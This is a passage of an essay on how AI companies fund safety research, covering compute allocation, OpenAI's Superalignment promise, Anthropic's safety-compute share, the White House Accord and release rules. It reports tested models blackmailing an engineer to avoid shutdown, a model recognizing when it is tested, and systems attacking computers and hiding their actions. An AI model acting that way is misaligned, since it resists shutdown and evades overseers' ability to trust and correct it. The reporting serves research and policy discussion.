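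The order probably reflects how badly each company was doing more than how it paid for research. Lucent's figure also includes people who left with the businesses it gave up. But none of the three arrangements in the table protected a laboratory when its parent was losing money.

Business-unit support seems to protect a laboratory from the units persuading headquarters to close it, but it offers little protection when the units themselves run short of money. A laboratory can win that support without depending on the units for most of its budget. AT&T's units rated its research, and McGroddy documented what IBM had gained from its own, while headquarters at both companies kept control of the total research budget. This left both laboratories dependent on headquarters, but a chief executive can decide to keep paying through a bad year, which the manager of a struggling unit has much less reason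 to do.

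## How AI companies pay for safety research

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to find and limit the harm when they don't. Much of it is done inside the companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A safety team in one of these companies, like a central laboratory, depends on money that others in the company earn.

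Anthropic and OpenAI each earn most of their revenue from one family of models, and headquarters pays for research out of that revenue and investors' money. Neither has an equivalent of General Electric's many business units. The closest thing is a product team, which turns a model into something customers will use and wants to release it on time. Headquarters can pay for safety work and direct it centrally, or leave it to the product teams.

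### Where the safety teams work

The companies have tried both. Anthropic has research teams for alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). A separate Safeguards team tries to prevent misuse of its products. By 2024 Google DeepMind had put its long-term safety researchers in the same organization as the people who did safety training for Gemini, its main commercial model.

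In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of these safety staff to the group that developed its generative AI products. Kodak did something similar on a larger scale when it assigned its researchers to business units. Such moves bring researchers closer to the people who can use their results, but also make them report to managers who have products to release.

Google DeepMind comes closest to having an internal contract. Its British company, DeepMind Technologies, earns its income by providing research services to other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. Its published accounts show that this income rose from £266 million in 2019 to £826 million in 2020, while costs rose by about a tenth. Most of the increase therefore probably came from a higher price, not from more research.

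Alphabet owns both sides of this arrangement, as AT&T mostly did with the license contracts, and may set the price for tax or accounting reasons. The payments don't show that any product team at Google chose the research. They also cover all of DeepMind Technologies' work, not just safety research.

### Computing time as a budget

Safety researchers need computing time as well as salaries. To test whether a new training method makes a model more honest, they may have to train several versions of the model and put thousands of questions to each. Without enough computing time, they can work on theory or experiment with small models but can't find out whether a result holds for the models the company sells.

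This resource, which the industry calls "compute", is expensive. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes one of Anthropic's smaller supply agreements, under which SpaceX provides capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, so 1% of the capacity costs $150 million a year. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, that would pay for 150 researchers.

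An AI company has to use the same chips to serve customers, train new models and run research. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion of compute commitments and still bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $17.0 billion. A company this short of chips could use almost any hour of its safety team's computing time for work that brings in revenue.

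A company can also take away compute more easily than salaries, because it can move chips to another project within a day but has to dismiss researchers to stop paying them. PARC's researchers got around a refusal by building their own computer, but a safety team can't build its own data centre, and the company is unlikely to let it run confidential models on someone else's chips.

A safety team can therefore have secure central funding for its staff and still lack authority over the budget for chips, the resource it needs most. The person who approves its chip requests may influence its research more than the person who pays its salaries.

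### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who had been head of alignment. OpenAI wanted to solve the problem within four years and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

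AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined the new one. Leike wrote at the time that 20% of compute was "not a small amount".

The amount depends on how one reads the promise. Suppose a company can do 100 units of computing in the first year and doubles its capacity every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years.

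| Meaning of "20%" | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of four years' computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all capacity as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of first-year capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of one year's capacity, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. The words "to date" seem to rule out a promise of a fifth of all future capacity, but "secured" may include chips that OpenAI had ordered and not yet received. If OpenAI had already contracted for most of its growth, the promise would come close to the 300 units in the first row. According to the technology news site OODA Loop, a member of the team described the promise as 20% of the company's compute, so at least some staff seem to have expected the larger amount.

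### Refused requests and the end of the team

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received the promised compute and that OpenAI repeatedly rejected its requests for chips. The team member in OODA Loop's account also said that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the 20%, and that these denials delayed the work and contributed to several resignations.

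These people were anonymous, and some may have been angry with the company. But Leike made a similar complaint publicly when he resigned in May 2024. Wccftech quotes him as writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was becoming harder to do. This is milder than saying the team never received its allocation, but it supports the claim that the team was short of chips.

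A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. Even the smallest reading of OpenAI's promise in the table gives the team 5% in the first year. OpenAI had not promised equal yearly amounts, so it may have intended to provide most of the compute later. The team lasted only about ten months, so nobody can know what it would have received by 2027.

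Sutskever resigned in the same month as Leike. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more safety researchers who had left that year, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI wrote that the 20% of compute had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was keeping the commitment. The original announcement gives this account some support, because OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to help solve the problem. But OpenAI also introduced the new team and the 20% in the same sentence, and people inside and outside the company generally thought the compute was for that team.

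OpenAI's reading, that the promise was to safety work in general, makes the promise much harder to check. One has to know what the company counts as safety, whereas one could check a promise to a single team by asking its leaders whether they got their chips.

OpenAI has since reorganized its safety staff several times. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI as capable as people. In February 2026 it also disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team it had set up in September 2024. Other groups continued to work on safety, including Preparedness, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

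OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured shows that central funding does not guarantee a budget. Headquarters funded the team, but the team still had to request chips case by case. The Bell System's license fee was a percentage of a known sum, whereas OpenAI published neither the amount of compute it had secured nor a yearly schedule, and it gave outsiders no way to check.

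Some refusals may have been sensible, since not every experiment is worth running. But reserving an amount in advance is meant to let the team make that judgement itself.

### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development driven by AI systems used about 12%.

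The 6% is a share of research and development compute, whereas OpenAI promised 20% of all the compute it had secured, so the two figures are not comparable. If a company used half its chips to serve customers and half for research and development, 6% of the research and development half would be 3% of the total.

Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training its most advanced models, so the share does not measure the company's whole effort, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The caveat is reasonable, since a team with a fifth of a company's researchers might need only 6% of its research chips.

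But a team whose requests were repeatedly refused would also use few chips, so the percentage can't distinguish the two cases. It would help to know how much compute the safety researchers requested, how much they received and how long they waited. At OpenAI, those figures would have revealed the dispute long before the resignations did.

A figure from a single week may also be unrepresentative, because safety research's share of computing depends on what else the company is running. Suppose a company devotes 100 units of computing to research and development, of which safety research uses 6 and a training run uses 40. When the run ends and the company uses those 40 units to serve customers instead, the safety share rises from 6% to 10% (6 of the remaining 60 units), although the safety researchers are doing the same work as before.

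It is also unclear what to count as safety research. For example, Anthropic uses automated systems to monitor its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. IT之家 reports that one system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags about 100,000 records of completed work each week and passes about 50 of them to human reviewers.

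This monitoring is clearly safety work, but not necessarily research. If a company counts it as safety research, its safety share may rise as it uses more agents, even if no one studies a new safety problem.

Anthropic has proposed a way to verify such figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes its plan to give independent evaluators from several organizations the kind of access its own risk assessors have. They would check Anthropic's safety practices and monitor measures such as the division of compute. The company also discussed reserving compute for safety as one possible use of these measures. A fixed reserve and outside evaluators would give its researchers two protections that the Superalignment team lacked.

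### Who controls the budget at Anthropic

Anthropic's leaders have more legal freedom than most to spend money on safety. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its public share sale, states that it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

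The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, can generally elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to the shareholders as a whole. These rules protect the founders from shareholders who might want to cut safety research, but they don't require the founders to fund any particular amount.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, doubts that the arrangement guarantees much, because in his reading the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thinks the company uses the S-1 to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He may be reading too much into it, because companies write such filings with lawyers and investors in mind.

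Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. Safety researchers therefore compete for chips with work the company considers essential to its survival.

Anthropic's safety budget thus depends on a few people at the top, as IBM's research budget did in 1993. The founders have said for years that the company exists for the sake of safety, which probably makes them more patient than a typical chief executive. But safety's share was 6% under these same leaders, while revenue was growing fast. It is unknown how they would divide the chips in a bad year.

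### A fixed share for safety

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, joined other researchers in calling on major AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Their proposal resembles a corporate assessment, which sets a percentage that managers can't renegotiate every year. The Bell System's license fee, a similar arrangement, lasted for decades.

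A third would be a very large change. If a company spends $9 billion on research and development and 6% of it on safety, the safety budget is $540 million. To reach a third it would have to spend $3 billion, more than five times as much. (Anthropic's 6% refers only to compute, so its share of spending may be higher.)

The economic argument for a common minimum is the spillover argument applied to competing companies instead of business units. A method for detecting dishonest models may be worth far more to the public than to any company, because an unsafe system could harm people who don't pay any of the companies for the research.

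A company that alone spent a third on safety would also have less to spend on better products than its rivals. Anthropic reasons similarly about the pace of development, according to Mowshowitz, and won't slow its work on more capable AI unless the rest of the industry does the same. A minimum level of safety spending for every company would remove much of the disadvantage, at least among the companies it covered.

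The most practical objection is that companies could relabel ordinary product work as safety research. The next table gives made-up figures for one company's research and development.

| Type of work | Share of the budget | Safety share if the company also counts this |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 6% | 6% |
| Testing new models for dangerous abilities | 5% | 11% |
| Training models to refuse harmful requests | 8% | 19% |
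| Monitoring the company's own AI agents | 5% | 24% |
| Reducing factual errors in answers | 10% | 34% |

This company can report either 6% or 34%, depending on which items it counts, without changing anything it does. Every item has some connection with safety, so including any one of them doesn't look dishonest. But the company would have paid for the work to reduce errors anyway, because customers want a model that makes fewer of them.

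Telephone regulators had the same difficulty with research at Bell Labs, and California's commission settled on a test of "direct and primary benefit" to subscribers. A similar test for AI might be whether a company would pay for the work if safety brought it no sales and no rule required the work.

That test would exclude some valuable research. According to AIwire, training models with human feedback was one of three main lines of work for Leike's earlier alignment team. It began as research into making models follow people's intentions, and it also made chatbots much more useful to customers. A strict rule might have stopped counting it as safety research once it began to make money.

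A simpler rule would require companies to publish the share for each type of work and let outsiders decide what to include. Companies could still misclassify a project, so auditors would have to examine individual projects. The California commission's accountants spent two years on AT&T's license contract, and an AI company's research can change completely in that time.

A fixed share has other problems, even if companies report it honestly. A company can't quickly find enough good researchers to spend five times as much, so some of the money would probably go to weak projects. The minimum may become the amount that every company spends. A third of the salary budget is much less useful to researchers if they still have to ask for chips.

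Governments and charitable foundations can also pay for safety research, mostly at universities and independent organizations, where researchers don't depend on a company's product plans. But these researchers still need the company's permission to use an unreleased model, so outside funding is a poor substitute for company funding when the research requires that access.

### What the White House Accord requires

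On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The later documents replace xAI with SpaceX, which Elon Musk also runs.

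The two-page accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It describes four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
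- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the other three layers.

None of the four layers comes with a budget, a headcount or a share of compute. The companies agreed on dates at a December meeting with the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) names the same six companies, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each has to do.

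| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

A company could meet all these commitments without paying for any new safety research. The internal team's job is to check whether existing controls work. That is closer to the job of Bell Labs' quality assurance staff, who inspected Western Electric's equipment, than to that of Bell Labs' scientists. The team may also be cheap. Twenty people at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

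The accord could still affect research budgets indirectly. The company has agreed to fix controls that a team finds failing, and if nobody knows how to fix one, the company has a reason to pay for research. The reports to the board committee also let safety staff reach directors without going through the managers responsible for products.

How much this helps will depend on the powers each company gives its internal team. The accord calls on companies to "empower" the team, but it does not give the team the right to claim chips for its tests or to stop a release. Bell Labs' quality assurance staff, by comparison, could stop a shipment.

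The companies will hire the external auditors who assess them, so an auditor who wants another contract has some reason to avoid offending the customer. The board committee could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor and approving the fee itself. Stan points out that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

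## Which safety research would product teams pay for?

An AI company could leave its product teams to buy some of its safety research, as General Electric did with most of its laboratory's projects. No AI company appears to have published a record of such purchases, so what the teams would buy has to be inferred from the industrial cases and the history of a few safety methods. Their choices would probably depend mainly on who benefits from the research and how soon.

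### Who benefits, and when

| Kind of safety work | Examples | Who benefits | When | Would a product team pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements to a current product | Fewer made-up or offensive answers, filters against common misuse | The product's customers | Within months | Probably |
| Tools for every model | Tests for dangerous abilities, interpretability, methods of alignment training | All the company's products, including later ones | Over several models | In part, though each team would prefer another to pay |
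| Work with outside or distant benefits | Defences against rare catastrophes, ways to control AI far more capable than people | The public, other companies, future users | Perhaps years ahead | Rarely |

Safety tools that work on every model have the same spillover problem as the $3 million project that three business units could use. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon is useful for a chatbot, a coding agent and next year's versions of both. If the chatbot's manager funded the test, the chatbot's budget would pay the whole cost and the chatbot would get only part of the benefit.

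Projects that use similar techniques can belong in different rows. A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting people protects sales. One that blocks help with biological weapons may work in much the same way, but it mainly protects people who have never used the product, and it annoys customers when it blocks legitimate biology questions.

### Human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method to become an ordinary part of a product. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) recount in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. Their paper applied it to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI sold to other companies through an online service.

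GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on a web page, which is different from doing what a user wants. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and ranked GPT-3's answers. A second model learned to predict these rankings. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

Customers had obvious reasons to want InstructGPT. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When answers were supposed to use only information from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Turning GPT-3 into the largest version of InstructGPT took about 1.8% of the computing used to train GPT-3 itself.

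One obstacle was what researchers call an "alignment tax", the performance a model loses when it is made safer. Ouyang and colleagues warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high tax. Early versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in. In January 2022, after more than a year of trials with customers, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first use of the company's alignment research in its product.

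OpenAI's Alignment team trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using requests that customers had typed into an earlier version of the model. No product team seems to have commissioned the work, so headquarters probably paid for it. A product team would have had good reason to pay for the method in 2021, but not in 2017, when researchers were testing it on video games and GPT-3 did not exist.

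The researchers also began with what customers wanted, which was a model that followed instructions, and left teaching it to refuse harmful ones for later. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could do harm, and when a user told it to be as biased as possible, it gave more toxic answers than GPT-3 did.

Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, thought product money would have produced it anyway. In a 2023 online discussion, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT wanted to make useful things and would have built RLHF or something equally good. Another commenter replied that no other laboratory focused on more capable AI had set up its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, which had hired many of the same people.

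If Christiano was right, central funding mostly made the method available sooner, whereas the critic's account implies that it paid for something commercially minded researchers had overlooked. The critic still did not count this as a success for safety, because they thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. A safety method that product teams are eager to adopt may also speed up the development that worries safety researchers.

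### Ethical advice and constitutional documents

A more recent method grew out of a failure found in 2025, when Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models included Claude 4, Anthropic's own leading family at the time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations, even though customers had begun to use Claude as an agent that could send e-mails and operate other software.

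The researchers compared several kinds of training data, measured in tokens (fragments of words). The rates in the table are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30m tokens | 15% |
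| Similar dilemmas, in which the model also explains its ethical reasons | about 30m tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85m tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the model advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3m tokens | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the tests. It also produced better results in a broader audit of the model's behaviour.

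In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The constitution describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, and Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that it "plays a crucial role" in training. With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

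Anthropic has used these techniques in every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5. Its researchers did the work, and Kutasov and colleagues mention no product team that asked for it or paid for it. Adoption was probably easy because the new data was cheap and the researchers were already helping to train the models that Anthropic sells. There was hardly any handover of the kind that went wrong at Philips and HP.

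The experiments also suggest that a product team that needed only a good test score might stop paying for such work too soon. The obvious way to improve a score before a launch is to train a model on dilemmas like those in the tests, and Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 this way. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

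The better method has limits too. The tests cover a small set of situations, and the researchers don't claim that the training would stop a model from learning to cheat at tasks that reward cheating. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training still often generalizes poorly.

### Interpretability before release

Sonnet 4.5's good scores were also less reliable because the model had become much better at recognizing when someone was testing it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recalls that the model seemed to show no misalignment at all in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers studied the model's awareness of being tested by examining its internal workings.

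Anthropic had funded interpretability research for years without getting a product from it. The team's main aim was to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts that people can make sense of. Lindsey says the team has shifted over the past year towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Another is a series of incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide what they had done, and investigators wanted to know what the model had been "thinking".

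The users of this research are the people who monitor and audit models, not the teams that sell them. A product team might pay to learn why its model keeps failing at a task, but it has much less reason to pay for evidence that a reassuring test result is wrong, since that evidence could delay a launch.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving problems directly and measuring the results. Neither team attributes the change to product teams taking over its budget. Research can become more short-term while headquarters still pays for it, as happened at IBM in the 1990s. The change may be sensible, because the researchers now have urgent problems that their methods can help with, although those methods came out of the earlier, longer-term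 research.

### A rule that makes product teams use safety research

In most industrial companies, a business unit could ignore research results it did not want. An AI company can make a safety measure a condition of releasing a model, so adoption does not depend on whether a product team wants to buy it.

Suppose a new product will earn $80 million a month. A filter against weapons misuse would cost $12 million a year to run and lose $10 million from customers it blocks by mistake, but bring in $2 million from cautious customers. Using the filter would cost the product team $20 million a year overall, so the team would not choose it, even if it prevented $100 million of expected harm to other people. If the company won't release the product without the filter, a month's delay would cost $80 million, four times the yearly cost of using the filter.

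The rule also creates demand for research. If researchers halved the filter's running cost and its mistakes, the team would save $11 million a year. Without the rule, the team would not have used a filter, so it would have paid nothing for a better one.

Anthropic has had such a rule since September 2023, when it committed under its Responsible Scaling Policy to stricter safeguards once a model became capable enough to be dangerous in particular ways. One requirement was strong protection against "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, from users seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest rewrite, says they prioritized this work largely because of the policy (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible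 Scaling Policy v3*).

Once researchers had invented the filters, engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints, decide which customers got exemptions, and make sure companies offering Claude on their own platforms used the same filters. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities. A Responsible Scaling Officer met them regularly and took part in decisions that could weaken the protection.

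A contract with one product team would not have secured all this co-operation. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy, though he is unsure that the result justified the effort. He has an interest in defending the general approach, and there is no similar company without a policy to compare Anthropic with. Some other AI companies have introduced filters against biological weapons, so the danger itself may account for part of the effect.

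Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, commits the company to keeping filters at least as strong as the first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic also publishes the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for work that is further from completion. It expects these goals to help with work that conflicts with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

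One of Anthropic's goals was to find jailbreaks in its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it offers to reward for finding them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a deadline of January 1, 2027 and reached the goal on October 6, 2026 with an automated system. Anthropic judged its own success, and it might have built the system without a public deadline.

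### Where the rule can fail

A release rule takes effect only when someone declares a model dangerous enough, and the stricter the rule, the more a company gains by concluding that it doesn't apply. In the example, a team that persuades the company its model doesn't need the filter saves $20 million a year. If the rule instead required safeguards that took a year to build, persuading the company that they weren't needed would be worth $960 million.

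Karnofsky felt this pressure at Anthropic. Earlier versions of the policy implied that the company would have to stop developing more capable models if it could not protect them against government-backed attackers, and he did not think it could do so in time. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, but does not think Anthropic gave in to it.

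The evidence is often inconclusive. *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low. It can't show that the risk is high either, and more powerful models are available before longer studies finish.

Anthropic can also change its own rule. In May 2025, the month it activated the stricter safeguards, it amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026 it removed the language that implied it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. It argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz regards this as abandoning earlier commitments.

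Williams and Freund are less critical in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and an escape clause had always made its commitment to do so conditional. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. But they worry that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and suggest that it could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap. That would connect the rule to the budget. The current policy does this only loosely, by making the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources".

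Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models. The policy requires an outside review only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

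A rule can also direct research towards the wrong things. Anthropic's security standard led it to concentrate on a few measures to prevent theft of its models, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements as a result.

A law would be harder for a company to rewrite. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most capable models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But in February 2026 Karnofsky saw nothing close to a law requiring specific, ambitious safeguards. He thinks governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. If so, safeguards that one company adopts voluntarily could later become legal requirements, creating demand for the same research at its competitors.

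### Product money or central money?

Product teams know how people use a model, which researchers can easily misjudge. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests that customers had typed into an early version of InstructGPT, 46% asked the model to write something and only 3.5% asked it to classify something. Models trained on collections of standard academic tasks did worse on these requests than InstructGPT. A safety team that depended on product money would have to keep learning how customers' requests differ from the tasks researchers use.

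Product funding might also give researchers better access to important models. Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training, which is how it found the gap in the models' safety training. A product team that has paid for an assessment has reason to provide the model, the computing time and the engineers to fix what the researchers find.

That reason disappears when the findings are unwelcome. A product team can decline to renew the contract of researchers whose results delay its launches, and the researchers would know this when choosing what to investigate. None of the industrial cases in the earlier sections is a direct test of this, but AT&T's research managers, whose pay depended on the business units' ratings, would have recognized the problem. Central funding makes researchers only partly independent, because headquarters also wants to launch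 products. It helps most if the person who approves the safety budget is not responsible for the launch date.

Central funding also suits tools that every model needs, although headquarters could match contributions from the product teams that expect to benefit first. It is probably the only internal source of money for research like the early work on RLHF, which took about five years to get from experiments on video games to a product.

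### How far the industrial comparison holds

Industrial laboratories served companies with many business units, but Anthropic and OpenAI each depend on one family of models. For these two companies, spillovers between units therefore matter less than spillovers to rivals and the public, which headquarters cannot charge for.

Research is also closer to products at AI companies than it was at HP and Philips, where researchers had to persuade engineers in another organization to take over their results. A new alignment training method can go straight into the next model. The StarCo study estimated that central control reduced the use of inventions by 7 to 14 percentage points, but this estimate has little relevance to methods that don't need such a handover. It may apply better to filters, which many departments have to support.

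Development cycles are also much shorter in AI. Lindsey calls 6 to 18 months the "medium term", while StarCo's central laboratory typically worked five to ten years ahead. The manager in the earlier example, who was unlikely to stay for ten years, has an 80% chance of still being there after one year. Product managers may therefore be willing to fund a good deal of work that counts as long-term in AI. They would still have little reason to fund preparation for systems that might not exist for several years.

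The most important difference is that safety research can leave the team that uses it worse off. A General Electric business unit that bought research expected to gain from a good result, whereas an AI product team may have to accept higher running costs, lost customers or a delay because the research succeeded. Product funding is therefore likely to leave larger gaps in safety research than business-unit funding left in industrial research.

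Some findings from industrial laboratories should still apply despite these differences. Whoever pays for research will influence which questions researchers study, and will tend to neglect benefits that go to others. Someone must also be ready to use the results, as the work on Anthropic's filters showed. Central funding does not guarantee that researchers will stay on long-term problems, since both interpretability teams turned to nearer-term ones even though no product team was paying for their work.

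Adoption is a less useful measure of success in AI safety than it was in industry. At General Electric, a research result that no business unit used was usually a disappointment. A safety test succeeds if it leads an AI company not to release a dangerous model, but that success won't show up in any product.
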